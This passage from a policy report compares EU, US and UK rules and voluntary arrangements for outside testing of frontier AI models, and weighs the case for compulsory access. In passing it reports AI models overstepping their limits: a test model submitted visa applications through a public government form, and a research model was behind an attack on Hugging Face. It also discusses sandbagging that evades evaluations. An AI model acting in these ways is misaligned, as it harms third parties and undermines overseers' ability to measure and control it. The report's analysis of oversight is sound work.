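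- After its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the process and on the differences between them. Readers can see how METR's opinion changed after Anthropic planned revisions to its report.

METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers of a vague description, such as "data on research productivity", learn that something is missing but not which conclusion it supported.

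Notes about redactions also depend on the evaluator's sense of what matters. In the pilot with four companies, METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main findings, and the report didn't mention every removal. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. Marking the place and approximate length of every cut would have required no such judgement and revealed very little.

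## What laws and governments can require

Among the EU, the US and the UK, only the EU gives a public authority a specific legal power to demand access to a leading AI model for testing. Government testers in the other two depend on agreements that companies can narrow or end. These were the main rules, proposals and promises in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Who gets access, and to what | If a company refuses |
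|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92, with detailed rules of July 2026 | In force | The European Commission and its experts, up to weights and employee-level access | Fines |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Evaluators the company chooses, with "appropriate" access | The Commission may question the company's compliance |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Not applicable |
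| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but companies choose whether to take part | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Pledge | An outside auditor | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Licensed verifiers, with unredacted records at any time | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| UK AISI's testing | Agreements with companies | AISI, with whatever the company provides | Nothing |

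### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. *Article 92*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows these evaluations for two reasons. The Commission can check whether a company is obeying the AI Act if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, a danger serious enough to affect health, safety or society across the EU, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. Neither reason covers routine testing of every new model.

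The Commission can start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. If it then demands access, it must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Act caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Companies could have argued for years about whether that included weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, settles much of this by allowing the European Commission to request source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a company can't offer a connection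 too slow for proper testing.

The draft of March 2026 contained much the same list. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, it ended with "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The final text allows the Commission more than employee-level access if an evaluation needs it, but the access must suit the purpose. The Commission would struggle to justify asking for weights to count how often a model refuses dangerous questions, but it would have a much better case if it suspected sandbagging.

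The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Compliance may be as hard to confirm as a private promise not to store test questions, but a company that secretly kept logs would be violating a legal order.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission may therefore be unable to demand access to a model that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It can, however, keep a model off the market if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act.

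### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject them for such ties. METR and Apollo have agreements with OpenAI, so a strict ban on experts with ties to AI companies would exclude some of the people who know the most about this work. A company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

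Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for tougher rules while the regulation was still a draft. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) draws a comparison with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. Uuk nevertheless proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others are qualified.

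The final regulation requires experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had requested. It also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. Several of Uuk's other requests are missing:

- Experts face no 12-month ban on joining an AI company after their appointment, so they could still go easy on a future employer.
- The Commission doesn't have to publish even a summary of what an evaluation found.
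- The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation.
- It doesn't expressly mention versions of a model without safeguards. The Commission could probably still get a helpful-only model if the company's employees can use one.

### The code of practice and "appropriate" access

Most outside testing in the EU will probably happen under the AI Act's code of practice, with evaluators whom the companies choose. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to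 the model, including its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Words like "appropriate" and "adequate" let the company decide first how much access to give. A developer could argue that a month of queries to a helpful-only model is appropriate for a biology test, which measures what the model can write. An evaluator looking for hidden goals could find the same access useless. Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels AL1 to AL3 to settle such disputes in advance, but the AI Office is not required to adopt them. A fixed minimum would make it harder for companies to offer too little access, but it would also force them to expose model internals for tests that may need more queries instead, such as the fairness audits by Goyal and colleagues.

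The AI Office has begun by considering how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on this question, planned for 15 July. The workshop was not meant to cover the experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92, so an organisation could be independent enough for a company's own evaluation but not for the Commission's.

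### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A company can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the definition is narrow. Goyal and colleagues say it centres on death, bodily injury, and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach started in an evaluation and injured nobody, so SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

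### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends. It may still influence later legislation, because it would create the first American system of compulsory outside checks on advanced AI.

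The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | None, but must publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | A yearly audit |
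| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, while a verifier has to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. Verifiers could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The summary doesn't mention a right to query the model or inspect its weights, so a verifier might have to rely on tests that others ran.

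A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and up to 90 days under a final one. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. This would address the Torchbearer Community's complaint that nobody has to act on a warning, although the Secretary would still decide whether to order a suspension.

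The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a weaker standard for "acceptable" precautions than the word suggests. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. A 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage, is an expected loss of $10 million. The developer of almost any successful commercial model could claim larger benefits than that. A verifier could take a stricter view of rare disasters, but the definition doesn't require it.

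Unlike California's law, the bill would require companies to report any loss of control of a model, even if no one is hurt, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably qualify. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this clause.

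The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (June 2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups to the broader draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further on testing. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

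### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

For now, federal testing in the United States is voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) set up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code, but the order's 30 days are a maximum.

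The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. On 21 May, Trump had refused to sign an earlier, more ambitious draft. The lobbying firm BGR attributes his refusal to reported objections from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

After the accidents of the summer, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's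 controls work, but news accounts of the two-page text mention no rules on what the auditor may see or publish.

The voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

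The White House took a firmer position on incident reporting in October, when its task force called reporting a national security obligation for all AI companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, attributed the change to Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The task force told companies to notify the government and fix the problem, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. It also didn't require companies to give testers access to models.

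### CAISSI's independence

CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May, companies gave it wider access under new agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised fast innovation. By autumn, the centre was in difficulty.

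*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, describes the centre as a very small organisation with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

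Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

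Neither report gives an example of an altered finding. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its conclusions have changed under pressure.

### The UK's access by agreement

Unlike the Commission, UK AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model or fine one that refuses. Companies give it access by agreement, which is why Anthropic could release Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. AISI did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the arrangement continued, but Anthropic could change its terms.

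Voluntary agreements have advantages for both sides. OpenAI prepared a version of GPT-5.5 and a set of queries for AISI's test. A company that resented the test could have responded to a legal order by helping less and involving more lawyers.

### The argument over compulsion

The strongest reason to require access by law is that companies can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. They can also deliver less than they promised, a common complaint about OpenAI's pilots. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse, so a voluntary system may test the most careful developers and miss the others. A legal right of access would also make testers less dependent on good relations with the companies.

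Uuk also argues, on technical grounds, that regulators need weights and hosting infrastructure to detect risks that ordinary queries miss. METR warned that its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The auditing game on sandbagging only partly supports Uuk's argument, because the auditors misjudged most of the models even with deep access. The right to demand weights helps only a regulator whose staff know how to use them, so Uuk also wants the Commission to pay for training and independent evaluators.

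One objection to compulsory access is that an authority that could collect weights from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. The EU's rules reduce this danger because the Commission can work on the company's own servers without keeping a copy of the weights. The Commission must also check an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. But if the company has switched off its logs, it may not notice when someone steals an expert's password. The Commission could keep its own record of each session and open it only if it suspected a leak.

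CAISSI's troubles support another objection, that governments may put political pressure on testers. A government that can suspend models and has close ties to certain companies could spare those companies and punish their rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would do the assessments, but an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. The bill offers some protection, since companies could challenge an emergency order in court, Congress would receive every order, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules on audits and verifiers. A voluntary system doesn't remove the problem, since CAISSI came under White House influence even though it couldn't compel companies to do anything.

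Publishing evaluation results would help against both political pressure and poor testing, but the existing rules are weakest on publication. The Commission can demand far more access than any private evaluator has received, yet the public may learn less from the Commission than from METR's redacted reports.

The remaining objection is that laws fix today's methods in place while AI changes every few months. The EU's regulation mostly avoids this by giving an open list of access types and leaving the choice of tests to each evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to explain how their methods will keep up, and verifiers would lose their licences if technology made those methods obsolete. The Act's computing threshold is less flexible, because officials would have to review it every two years but could only raise it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer than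 10^26 calculations, the law would not cover those models until Congress changed it.
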